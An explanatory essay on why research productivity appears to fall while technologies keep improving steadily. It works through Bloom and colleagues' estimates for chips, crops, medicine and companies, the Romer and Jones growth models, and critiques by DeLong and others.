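# Rising research effort behind steady technological progress, and whether AI changes it

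## Research productivity and the model used to measure it

Many technologies have improved at a nearly constant percentage rate for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The amount of research behind several of these trends has grown enormously. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the US economy as a whole. They found almost everywhere that research effort rose while the percentage improvement per researcher fell. According to the version published in 2020, doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

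A steady trend can therefore hide fast-growing spending. The straight line on a logarithmic chart is not a property of the technology alone, because an industry has had to spend more each year to extend it. Anyone who wants to project the line forward needs to know whether that spending can keep growing. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where capabilities have risen quickly alongside the number of researchers and the computing power they use. Unlike any earlier technology, AI might also be able to do research itself, in which case research effort could grow much faster than any country can train scientists. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the easy gains run out, which economists have a standard way to measure.

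### Improvement per researcher

Bloom and colleagues begin with an accounting identity in which a technology's percentage growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 per cent a year, and thirty years later it takes 4,000 to raise it by the same 2 per cent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. The researchers may be just as able and work just as hard, but four times as many are needed for the same percentage gain.

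By Bloom and colleagues' count, the great majority of recent papers on economic growth assumed that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a fixed percentage rate forever. This assumption can be tested, whereas the identity is true by definition. Much policy depends on whether the assumption holds. If it does, a government that permanently pays for more researchers raises the growth rate permanently. If it doesn't, the extra researchers speed up growth for a while and leave technology at a higher level, but the growth rate drifts back.

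### Why the measure divides spending by wages

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of highly educated workers. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when such workers earn an average of $100,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, even if it spent half the money on microscopes. A simple headcount would leave out the machines and materials used in research, and would count a star researcher and a novice equally.

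Research spending is divided by a wage rather than an ordinary price index because the assumption under test is about what a constant number of people can achieve. Take an economy with a constant population that always spends 2 per cent of its output on research, and suppose that the optimistic assumption is true there, so that this effort yields 2 per cent growth every year. After 35 years, output has doubled, and so have wages and the research budget, both adjusted for consumer prices. The larger budget still hires the same number of people, and growth is still 2 per cent, so dividing by the wage correctly shows that research productivity has not changed. Dividing by a price index would wrongly show that it had halved.

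The wage adjustment also partly accounts for differences in researcher quality. If firms hire the best researchers first and weaker ones later, the later recruits earn less and so add less to measured effort.

The wage series tracks the average income of men with at least four years of college, and the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to college. If so, the series rises more slowly than the wage of a graduate of constant ability, and using it overstates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used output per person instead of the graduate wage. This supports the direction of the trend more than the exact size of any one estimate.

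### The idea production function

To say how research effort turns into progress, economists write down an idea production function. In the general form that covers the cases below, it is

(dA/dt)/A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level the technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field. For a whole economy, A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital. dA/dt is the change in A per unit of time, so the left-hand side is the percentage rate of improvement, written g_A. S is research effort, and the constant α sets how much progress a given effort yields at the starting level.

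The argument depends on the two remaining parameters, both of which are exponents. The duplication parameter λ determines how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is one, but less than doubles it if λ is below one, perhaps because two laboratories race towards the same result and one of them wastes its time. The depletion parameter β determines how past progress affects present research. Each time the technology doubles, the percentage gain from a given research effort falls by a factor of 2^β, so the gain is unchanged if β is zero, drops by about 29 per cent if β is 0.5, and halves if β is one.

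Bloom and colleagues set λ to one for their main results. They argue that the wage measure already allows for weaker recruits, that a gradual expansion of research should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and that the literature has not agreed on a better value. One earlier model allows λ above one because researchers help each other. The wage measure does adjust for falling talent, but not for duplication, since two excellent teams that make the same discovery in the same month both draw full salaries. The choice of λ therefore remains open, and Bloom and colleagues also report results for a λ of three-quarters. A lower λ shrinks the measured decline in research productivity without reversing it. Even halving the growth of research effort, which they regard as an extreme adjustment, would leave a decline.

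### Romer's model and Jones's

The optimistic assumption comes from the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, in which each researcher adds a constant percentage to the stock of knowledge, however large that stock already is. In the notation above, β is zero and λ is one. The reasoning is that knowledge is what economists call nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. A researcher today can draw on everything that earlier researchers found, and in Romer's model this advantage is exactly large enough to keep the percentage gain per researcher constant.

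Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compares Romer's model with its successors and points out that it makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers should therefore double the growth rate, and an exponentially growing population should make the growth rate rise exponentially too. This did not happen in the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that evidence from industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit the evidence.

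In Romer's model, new knowledge rises in proportion to the existing stock of knowledge, A. Jones instead makes it rise in proportion to A^φ, with φ below one. Dividing both sides by A gives the function above, with β equal to 1 − φ. If φ is between zero and one, past discoveries still help present researchers, but by less than Romer supposed. Each researcher adds more knowledge than a predecessor did, but this is a smaller percentage of the stock because the stock has grown even faster. If φ is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder, and each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

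In Jones's model, sustaining exponential growth requires an ever-larger research staff. Since the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, long-run growth ultimately requires a growing population. A subsidy that moves more people into research raises growth temporarily and leaves the country permanently richer than it would have been, but it does not change the long-run growth rate.

Other economists defended the older conclusion by suggesting that a larger economy may make more kinds of product, so that the number of researchers per product stays constant and each product improves at a constant rate. Jones shows that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If the proposal were right, research productivity could fall in national statistics while staying constant for each technology, which is why Bloom and colleagues measured chips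 and crops separately.

### What steady progress requires

The idea production function determines how fast research effort must grow to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. The derivation has four steps.

1. Progress is steady when g_A, the left-hand side, does not change over time.
2. The right-hand side must then stay constant too. Since α is fixed, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls.
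3. If research effort grows at the rate g_S, then S^λ grows at the rate λ·g_S. If the technology grows at the rate g_A, then A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A.
4. The two rates must be equal, so λ·g_S = β·g_A, and for any β above zero this gives g_A = (λ/β)·g_S.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. When progress is steady, r is the percentage gain in technology for each one per cent growth in research effort. If β is zero, the ratio is undefined and step 4 requires that research effort not grow. Any growth in research effort would then make progress accelerate, which is the awkward prediction of Romer's model.

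An example with round numbers shows how much β matters. Suppose a technology starts with 100 researchers and doubles every five years, and λ is one. It improves fourfold in ten years and 64-fold in thirty.

| | Level of technology | Researchers needed if β = 0 | Researchers needed if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After 10 years | 4 | 100 | 200 |
| After 30 years | 64 | 100 | 800 |

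The technology improves identically in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from a chart of the technology alone. With β at 0.5, the staff has to grow with the square root of the technology, or about 7 per cent a year, which is half the technology's growth rate. Research productivity falls to one-eighth of its starting value over the thirty years. If researchers also duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.75, the staff must reach 1,600 instead of 800.

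Now suppose the money runs out and the staff stays at 100. If β is zero, the trend continues and the technology reaches 64 times its starting level after thirty years. If β is 0.5, progress slows but does not stop. The technology reaches nearly three times its starting level after ten years and about nine and a half times after thirty, by which point the yearly rate of improvement has dropped from 14 per cent to under 5.

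When research effort grows at a constant rate, the technology's growth rate moves towards r times that rate. If the technology is improving faster than this, depletion outweighs the growth in effort and progress slows; if it is improving more slowly, progress speeds up. The adjustment can take a very long time. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, likewise describes the long-run growth rate as the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns. He argues that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because education improved and a rising share of the world's people went into research. Neither education nor the research share can rise without limit, so half a century of steady growth is weaker evidence about the next half-century than it appears.

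Steady trends also show only the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, and not their separate values. If a technology improves by 10 per cent a year while research effort grows by 5 per cent, r is two, which fits a λ of one with a β of 0.5 as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. Bloom and colleagues fix λ at one, so they can calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, that is roughly 7 per cent over 35 per cent, or 0.2. For the US economy, it is about 5 per cent over 1.5 per cent, and their fuller calculation gives 3.4.

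Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β is much lower for chips, meaning that each doubling of chip density reduces research productivity only a little. The fall was so fast because the industry kept adding researchers and went through many doublings quickly. In terms of r, one per cent more research effort goes with five per cent more chip density in the long run, but only about 0.3 per cent more TFP.

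### Is percentage growth the right yardstick?

This measure of research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues follow earlier growth theory and count equal percentage gains as equal numbers of ideas. An innovation that takes a chip from 1,000 transistors to 1,100 counts the same as one that takes it from 1 billion to 1.1 billion. They say they chose this definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

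The economist Brad DeLong thought the result depended too much on the convention of modeling progress as exponential growth. He was responding to an early draft, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold rather than the later 18-fold. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense as they were. The first doubling added only the original density, while the next must add about 32 million times that amount. He sees no reason to be surprised that this takes 25 times as many people, and argues that exponential models are easy to write down but are not therefore the natural default. After the later version came out, DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, granted that progress is getting harder in the specification the paper adopts, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

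He has a fair case about the word "harder", at least for chips. Research productivity in his example has risen more than a millionfold if it is measured by the density each researcher adds rather than by the percentage increase. In Jones's terms, this happens whenever β is between zero and one.

But the objection to using percentages does not apply to the economy as a whole. With β at 3.4, well above one, the absolute gain in TFP per researcher has fallen too. DeLong's arithmetic about millionfold improvements does not apply to TFP, which has risen only a few times over since the 1930s. Percentages are also useful for measuring living standards. If a 2 per cent rise in income means about as much to a rich person as to a poor one, equal percentage gains are equal gains in welfare.

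Even where DeLong is right about the wording, changing the units used to measure a technology doesn't change how many researchers a given trend requires. If we measure the technology in the earlier example, where β is 0.5, by its square root, it goes from 1 to 8 over thirty years instead of from 1 to 64, and β becomes 1. Each researcher now adds the same absolute amount every year, indefinitely, so on this scale nothing is getting harder. The project still needs 800 researchers in year thirty to stay on trend. The change of units does alter β and r, so comparing their values across fields requires knowing the units.

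Matt Clancy's newsletter essay *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* usefully separates two claims in the work by Bloom and colleagues. The formal purpose of that work was to test a prediction of certain growth models, and percentage growth is the right measure for the test because it is what those models predict. The paper is more widely known for showing that the R&D needed for further technological improvement keeps rising in one field after another. DeLong's objection leaves the test of the models intact but removes the suggestion that something has gone wrong with research.

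Ideas can get harder to find without stagnation following, as the formula shows. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that people outside academic economics have often misread the paper as predicting that progress is about to end. Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run ever faster to keep her place. They predict that growth will slow if research effort stops growing as fast as it has, and they think this may already have contributed to the weak productivity growth of recent years.

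## The growth in researchers behind Moore's law

For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues use one series for research effort and one for output, which is the number of transistors on a computer's central processor. They assume this number doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is continuous growth of 35 per cent a year, instead of measuring its growth year by year.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by starting with the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. The list includes Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Some of these companies also make products that have little to do with chips, so Bloom and colleagues use US patents to estimate the relevant share of R&D. If a quarter of a conglomerate's recent patents are in the semiconductor class, they count a quarter of its R&D. They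 then divide the total by the wage of skilled workers.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, as Romer's model assumes, 18 times the effort would have brought 18 times the growth rate, and the doubling time would have dropped from two years to about six weeks.

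### How much more research each doubling took

The same figures give the cost of each doubling. The arithmetic below is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's numbers.

1. At two years per doubling, the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 doublings.
2. An 18-fold rise spread evenly over 21.5 doublings is a factor of 18^(1/21.5), or 1.144, for each one. Every doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.
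3. Each doubling lowers research productivity by a factor of 2^β, so 2^β is 1.144 and β is 0.19.
4. With the duplication parameter λ at one, the return to research r is 1/0.19, or about 5.

Bloom and colleagues publish a β of 0.2, which agrees after rounding. If the first doubling took 100 researchers, the second took 114 and the third 131. The number was nearly 200 after ten years and five doublings, and 1,800 by 2014. Setting λ at three-quarters would lower β to 0.15 and leave r at 5.

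Depletion in chips is thus mild, but its effect added up over many doublings. The model implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold (ten doublings) by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold (21.5 doublings), and their growth would have slowed to 9 per cent a year.

### Which research counts

Only some of chip companies' research helps to fit more transistors on a processor, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with different rules for counting R&D. Their broad count includes all the R&D of specialised chip firms such as Intel, and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Their narrow count applies patent shares to every firm. In some versions they also halve the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron, that focus on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions. The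 baseline appears to be the broad count without this discount. The last two columns of the table are again calculated from the published results, with λ set to one.

| What the count includes | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Decline per year | Extra research per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 14% | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 10% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, with discount | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12% | 6.2 |
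| Broad, with discount | 26-fold | 7.6% | 16% | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 31% | 2.5 |

The discount makes the measured fall larger on both counts. This can only happen if the discounted firms did a bigger share of the research in the early years than later.

The narrow and broad counts differ greatly for companies such as Intel. Semiconductors accounted for three-quarters of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010, so the narrow count, which uses patent shares to estimate relevant R&D, excludes more than nine-tenths of the company's recent R&D. Some of that research surely had nothing to do with Moore's law. But patent shares are a crude guide to spending, and chipmakers also have to design processors that use the transistors they can make. The narrow count may therefore exclude too much research,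 while the broad count probably includes too much.

The 347-fold figure for Intel alone is a poor measure of how hard the research became. Intel was a young company in 1971, with just 0.4 per cent of the semiconductor R&D that Bloom and colleagues estimate for that year, and other firms did nearly all the research behind the early doublings. If Intel's R&D grew 347-fold from that base while the total grew eightfold, its share would have reached about 17 per cent. *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024), by the market-research firm TechInsights, puts Intel's share of the industry's R&D at 16 per cent in 2023. The two shares come from different data, but they suggest that most of the 347-fold rise reflects Intel's growth relative to the rest of the industry.

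In a harsher critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that even the eightfold rise could disappear. They start with the narrow count and make three further adjustments. First, they suppose that semiconductor firms now work on twice as many applications, such as solar cells and sensors, so that only half of the remaining research concerns processors. This reduces the rise to fourfold. They then suppose that the typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as top talent moved into software, and that this cuts ideas per person by a factor of four. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make each researcher half as productive. Under these assumptions, the relevant research effort has halved since 1971.

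Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their point about new applications is good, because the patent class covers semiconductors of every kind. If the rise was only fourfold, each doubling took about 7 per cent more research and r is close to 11. But the factor of two is a guess, and they offer no count of applications to support it.

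The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy are less convincing as corrections to the measurement. The wage measure already allows in part for weaker recruits, so a full adjustment for talent would double-count part of the effect. Bureaucracy would be a cause of the fall in research productivity, so adjusting for it wouldn't show that the fall didn't happen. A company that wants the next doubling has to pay for the extra staff whether physics or bureaucracy makes them necessary. The cause does matter if β is read as a fact about nature, because a better-run industry might have a lower β if bureaucracy is part of the cause.

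### Research missing from the count

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that systematically undercounting early R&D would exaggerate the growth in research effort. They included defunct and forgotten firms to reduce this risk, but they cannot rule it out. If they missed half of the research done in 1971 and none of the research done in 2014, the true rise was ninefold, each doubling took 11 per cent more research than the last, and r is about 7. Removing the decline in research productivity altogether would require a much larger undercount, of 94 per cent of the 1971 total.

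Research outside companies is harder to measure because company accounts do not cover universities and government laboratories. The missing part may have been larger in 1971 than in 2014. It is difficult to correct for this exactly, even for the United States. In *Sparking Innovation* (2020), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of US chip makers, reported that the government had no official summary of its semiconductor research programmes.

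Chip makers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that these spillovers can't explain their result, because outside help would raise measured research productivity, and they found a fall. This is right if the help was constant, which would leave the trend unchanged, or growing, which would hide part of the decline. But if other fields contributed more in the 1970s than they do now, the measured decline would be too steep. Bloom and colleagues do not test for this.

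### Transistor counts as the measure of progress

Bloom and colleagues refer to chip density, but they use the number of transistors per chip, which can rise because transistors get smaller or because chips get bigger. The difference has little effect on β. If chips had grown tenfold in area since 1971, that growth would account for a little over three of the 21.5 doublings. The same 18-fold rise in effort would then have produced about 18 doublings of density, and β would be 0.23 instead of 0.19.

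A more serious problem is that transistor density leaves out other kinds of improvement. According to *Moore's Law at Forty* (2006), the key factor is cost, and the average price of a transistor had dropped to about a ten-millionth of a dollar. Research that reduces factory waste makes transistors cheaper without putting more of them on a chip. Bloom and colleagues also note that designers have shifted their attention from speed towards saving energy. Such work adds to measured research effort but not to measured output, so research productivity seems to have fallen further than it did. Bloom and colleagues considered using computing performance per watt or the cost of information technology instead, but chose the transistor count because it is the original and most famous form of the law.

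Progress was also less regular than the straight line. Mollick (2006) contrasts the law's strong reputation with its actual performance, and describes how firms adopted its predictions as production goals, which made the predictions look more reliable. Because firms aimed for a steady rate, it is less surprising that output stayed close to one while research budgets grew. The 18-fold figure compares 1971 with 2014, so unevenness in between does not affect it. A slowdown near the end would increase it. For example, if the doubling time had already lengthened to three years by 2014, research productivity would have fallen 27-fold.

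### Chip research since 2014

Spending on chip research has continued to climb. The industry spent $58.9 billion on R&D in 2017, based on figures in I-Connect007's *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017*, and a then-record $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021). Forecasters at the time expected $89.3 billion by 2025, but spending passed that level by 2023. TechInsights put Intel's $16.0 billion at 16 per cent of the world total that year, which implies about $100 billion. In 2024 the 20 largest companies alone spent nearly $99 billion, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to TechInsights data reported by TechSpot.

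Research spending grew by about 9 per cent a year from 2017 to 2023. Comparing this with the earlier series requires dividing spending by wages. If skilled pay rose by 3 to 4 per cent a year, which is an assumption rather than a measured figure, research effort grew by 5 to 6 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 6.8 per cent of 1971 to 2014. The comparison is loose because the recent totals lack the patent weights and probably exclude equipment makers, since DIGITIMES (2024) lists contract manufacturers, design firms and companies that do both when describing the Asian part of the 2023 total.

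Much of the new R&D spending may also have little to do with transistor density. Nvidia, which designs processors, raised its R&D by 47 per cent to $12.5 billion in 2024. TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies and has to make the transistors smaller, raised its R&D by only 8.8 per cent to $6.36 billion. In China, 221 listed semiconductor companies spent 94 billion yuan on R&D that year, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Chipmakers Ramp Up R&D Spending in 2024* (2025). Any of that spending that goes towards catching up with foreign rivals increases the world's research effort without advancing the best chips.

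A steeper decline since 2014 would therefore have to come mainly from slower progress in the chips themselves, and there are signs of that. According to The Next Platform, Intel said in July 2015 that moving to a smaller manufacturing process now took three years instead of two or two and a half. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* also mentions reports from processor designers that progress has slowed. If transistor counts now double every three years, their growth rate has dropped from 35 to 23 per cent. That alone would cut research productivity by a third, about as much as six years of the earlier decline, and the continued growth in research effort would cut it further.

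This is weaker evidence than the series up to 2014. Intel's schedule is not the whole industry's, and Qualcomm was already selling chips made with a 10-nanometre process while Intel was still arguing that it had kept its lead in manufacturing. A longer wait between processes also need not slow the growth in density if each new process more than doubles it. The trend has probably steepened somewhat, but the available figures do not support a new value of β.

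Growth in chip sales indicates how quickly the industry can afford to expand its research. World chip sales grew by 6.8 per cent a year between 2001 and 2024, from $139.0 billion to $630.5 billion, according to SIA (2025). If R&D remains a fixed share of sales and skilled pay rises by 3 per cent a year, research effort can grow by a little under 4 per cent a year. If r, the long-run ratio of growth in transistor counts to growth in research effort, is about 5, transistor counts would eventually double every three and a half to four years. The industry could speed this up for a time by spending a larger share of sales on R&D, but Intel already spends 33.6 per cent of its revenue on it. Faster growth in sales would help more. Sales rose by 19.7 per cent in 2024, and if they kept rising at that rate, the industry could more than pay for the old pace of doubling every two years.

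## Crops, drugs, firms and whole economies

Chips could be a special case, so Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation for four crops, medicine, listed companies and the US economy. Each case needs its own measure of progress, and some measures are much better than others. The figures below for crops, deaths from disease, and companies followed over three or four decades appear in the version published in 2020. Those for drug approvals, the shorter company sample and the national economy come from the 2017 working paper, as do most values of β, the depletion parameter.

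### Crop yields

An ear of corn is much the same product today as it was fifty years ago, which makes progress in farming easier to measure than in most industries. Bloom and colleagues take the average US yield per acre for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, smooth out the effects of weather, and calculate growth over the following five years. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* attributes nearly all of the gain in Iowa's corn yields to denser planting. Each plant bears about as much as one did in 1963, but farmers fit more than twice as many on an acre.

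Research effort is public and private US research spending on each crop, divided by the wage of skilled workers. A narrow count covers only seed research, through cross-breeding and genetic modification. A wide count adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and what happens after the harvest.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
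|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold. The 23-fold rise in research effort would have caused a 23-fold fall on its own, but yield growth also dropped to less than half its earlier rate. For cotton, productivity on the wide count rose by 1.3 per cent a year, because yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, which more than made up for the extra research. Five-year growth rates at the two ends of the period therefore strongly affect the results, even after smoothing.

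The wide count is probably the better one, because a pesticide that saves part of a harvest raises the yield just as a better seed does. From 1969, seed research for corn grew 23-fold while the wide total grew 5.3-fold, so seed research can have made up at most 23 per cent of that total at the start. Part of the growth in seed research may therefore reflect a shift from chemicals to seeds rather than a growing effort to raise yields.

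Even with the wide count of research, yields may be too narrow a measure of output. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* points out that a pest-resistant variety can save farmers money on pesticides without adding much to the harvest, and that drought resistance doesn't raise yields in a year with normal rain. But for the productivity of corn research to have stayed constant, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent, and the essay argues that so large a fall is implausible. This answers the objection well for corn and soybeans. It is weaker for wheat, where research effort on the wide count only doubled, and the essay also notes long periods when research on cotton and wheat was roughly flat while yields kept growing.

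Average yields would also understate progress if farmers had moved onto worse land. Bloom and colleagues reply that the total area planted with some of these crops shrank, and that land quality would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast to explain the result. They find the same pattern in data for individual states. They prefer yield per acre to yield per farmer because tractors and satellite navigation greatly affect yield per farmer, and their count of research spending excludes research on those technologies.

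### New drugs and Eroom's law

For medicines, Bloom and colleagues count the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. These are chemical or biological drugs that the agency has not approved before. The figures for research spending come from annual surveys, begun in 1970, by PhRMA, the trade association of US drug companies. The surveys include research that member companies do abroad but leave out research that foreign companies do outside the United States.

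Research effort rose ninefold, while the number of drug approvals showed little trend for most of the period. Research productivity had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to one-fifth by 2014.

These figures use the number of new drugs, whereas the crop figures use percentage growth. Using the number makes the decline in research productivity look milder. If companies add 30 drugs a year to a stock of 300, the stock grows by 10 per cent, but once there are 1,500 drugs, the same 30 add only 2 per cent. Measured by percentage growth, research productivity would have fallen even if spending had stayed constant. The count also gives every drug equal weight, although only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes.

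Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, had already called this long decline Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted R&D spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. An 11-fold fall between 1970 and 2007 is close to that rate, with a halving every 10.7 years. Some difference is expected because the 11-fold figure divides R&D spending by wages instead of prices, which gives slower growth in research effort.

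The recovery from an 11-fold to a fivefold fall means research productivity more than doubled in seven years. It seems to have stayed roughly level since then. The FDA's drug centre approved about 32 novel drugs a year from 2010 to 2014 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024, an increase of a little over half. Over the same decade, PhRMA's members roughly doubled their annual R&D spending, to about $100 billion. If skilled pay rose by 3 to 4 per cent a year, that spending bought 35 to 50 per cent more research effort, an increase slightly smaller than the one in approvals. Eroom's law therefore no longer describes the trend, but a unit of research effort still produces far fewer drugs than it did in 1970.

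With a fixed positive β, research productivity can only fall as a field advances, so the idea production function doesn't explain a recovery. Either something else improved, or the number of approved drugs no longer measures the same thing. For example, approvals can rise because companies turn to rarer diseases, which need smaller trials. In that case, the benefit to patients may have recovered less than the number of drugs.

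### Years of life saved

A more direct measure of medical progress is how much longer people live. Life expectancy doesn't grow by a constant percentage. In the United States it has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the life expectancy of women in whichever country has the highest has gained 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in years of life saved instead of percentages. For a given disease, they multiply three numbers:

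1. the share of all deaths that the disease causes;
2. the average number of years that a person loses by dying of it;
3. the percentage fall in mortality from the disease.

Suppose, with round numbers, that cancer causes a quarter of deaths, that each victim loses ten years of life, and that cancer mortality falls by 2 per cent. The gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.05 years per person, or 50 years for every 1,000 people.

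Research spending is hard to divide between diseases, so the measure of research effort is the number of publications about each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. A narrower count includes only publications that report on clinical trials.

| Disease | Growth in trials | Fall in years saved per trial | Growth in all publications | Fall in years saved per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
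| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |

For heart disease, the yearly gain in life was about the same at the end of the period as at the start, so the whole decline in research productivity comes from the growth in research. For cancer, the years of life saved each year peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people, then dropped to about 60 in the 2000s. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards. Each trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder.

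The medical case studies are the least reliable. A publication about a trial with 50 patients counts as the same amount of research effort as one about a trial with 5,000, and researchers may publish more papers from the same amount of work. Estimated productivity in cancer research fell by a sixth or by four-fifths, depending on which count is used. The measures of output are also doubtful. The cancer figures use the share of patients who survive for five years after diagnosis, and earlier diagnosis raises that share even if patients die on the same date. Deaths from heart disease fall when people stop smoking, regardless of what cardiologists discover. Productivity falls for breast cancer and heart disease with either count, but the size of the fall deserves little weight.

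### Companies

Case studies can mislead if they happen to cover unusual industries. For a broader sample, Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of listed US companies' accounts. It contains 15,128 firms that have reported R&D spending since 1980.

They measure progress by the growth of a company's sales, stock-market value, number of employees or sales per employee, averaged over each decade. The first three measure size, which can also reflect new ideas. In many economic models, a good idea eventually makes a company bigger, because the company becomes more productive and takes on workers until its sales per worker are back in line with those of other companies.

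The main sample includes only companies that have at least three yearly growth figures in a decade and appear in two consecutive decades. It excludes decades in which a company shrank, on the grounds that innovation does not cause a company to shrink, and the years 2008 and 2009, because of the financial crisis. The following averages use sales as the measure and give more weight to companies with more researchers.

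| Companies observed over | Number of companies | Growth in effort | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades | 1,712 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold | 13.6% |
| Three decades | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 11.1% |
| Four decades | 149 | 13.7-fold | 40-fold | 12.3% |

Research productivity falls by 9 to 15 per cent a year on the other measures of size, and by 4 to 8 per cent on sales per employee. Companies vary widely around these averages. Research productivity rose in 22 per cent of the companies observed over two decades, 12 per cent of those observed over three, and 15 per cent of those observed over four. In each sample, it was roughly constant, rising or falling by less than 1 per cent a year, in fewer than 5 per cent of companies.

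Leaving out decades of decline could distort the result, so Bloom and colleagues also ran the analysis with those decades included, setting any growth below 1 per cent to 1 per cent. This increased the three-decade sample to 986 companies and reduced the fall in research productivity from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold. When they also trimmed the same number of companies with very high growth, the fall was sixfold.

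These checks do not correct for companies' tendency to grow fastest when they are young. A company with $10 million in sales may grow by 30 per cent a year, but it can't keep doing so until its sales reach $100 billion. If its laboratory expands along with its sales, its measured research productivity falls sharply even though its scientists find ideas as easily as before. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which benefits nobody outside the company. For these reasons, the company figures are much better evidence that the decline is widespread than that it runs at 11 per cent a year.

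In the published version, Bloom and colleagues add results from the US Census of Manufacturing, which also covers companies not listed on a stock market. Research productivity in these data falls by 7.8 per cent a year in the main calculation and by 4.9 to 8.1 per cent in its variants. The decline is still 6.0 per cent in the variant that counts scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages, so the wage adjustment does not produce the trend.

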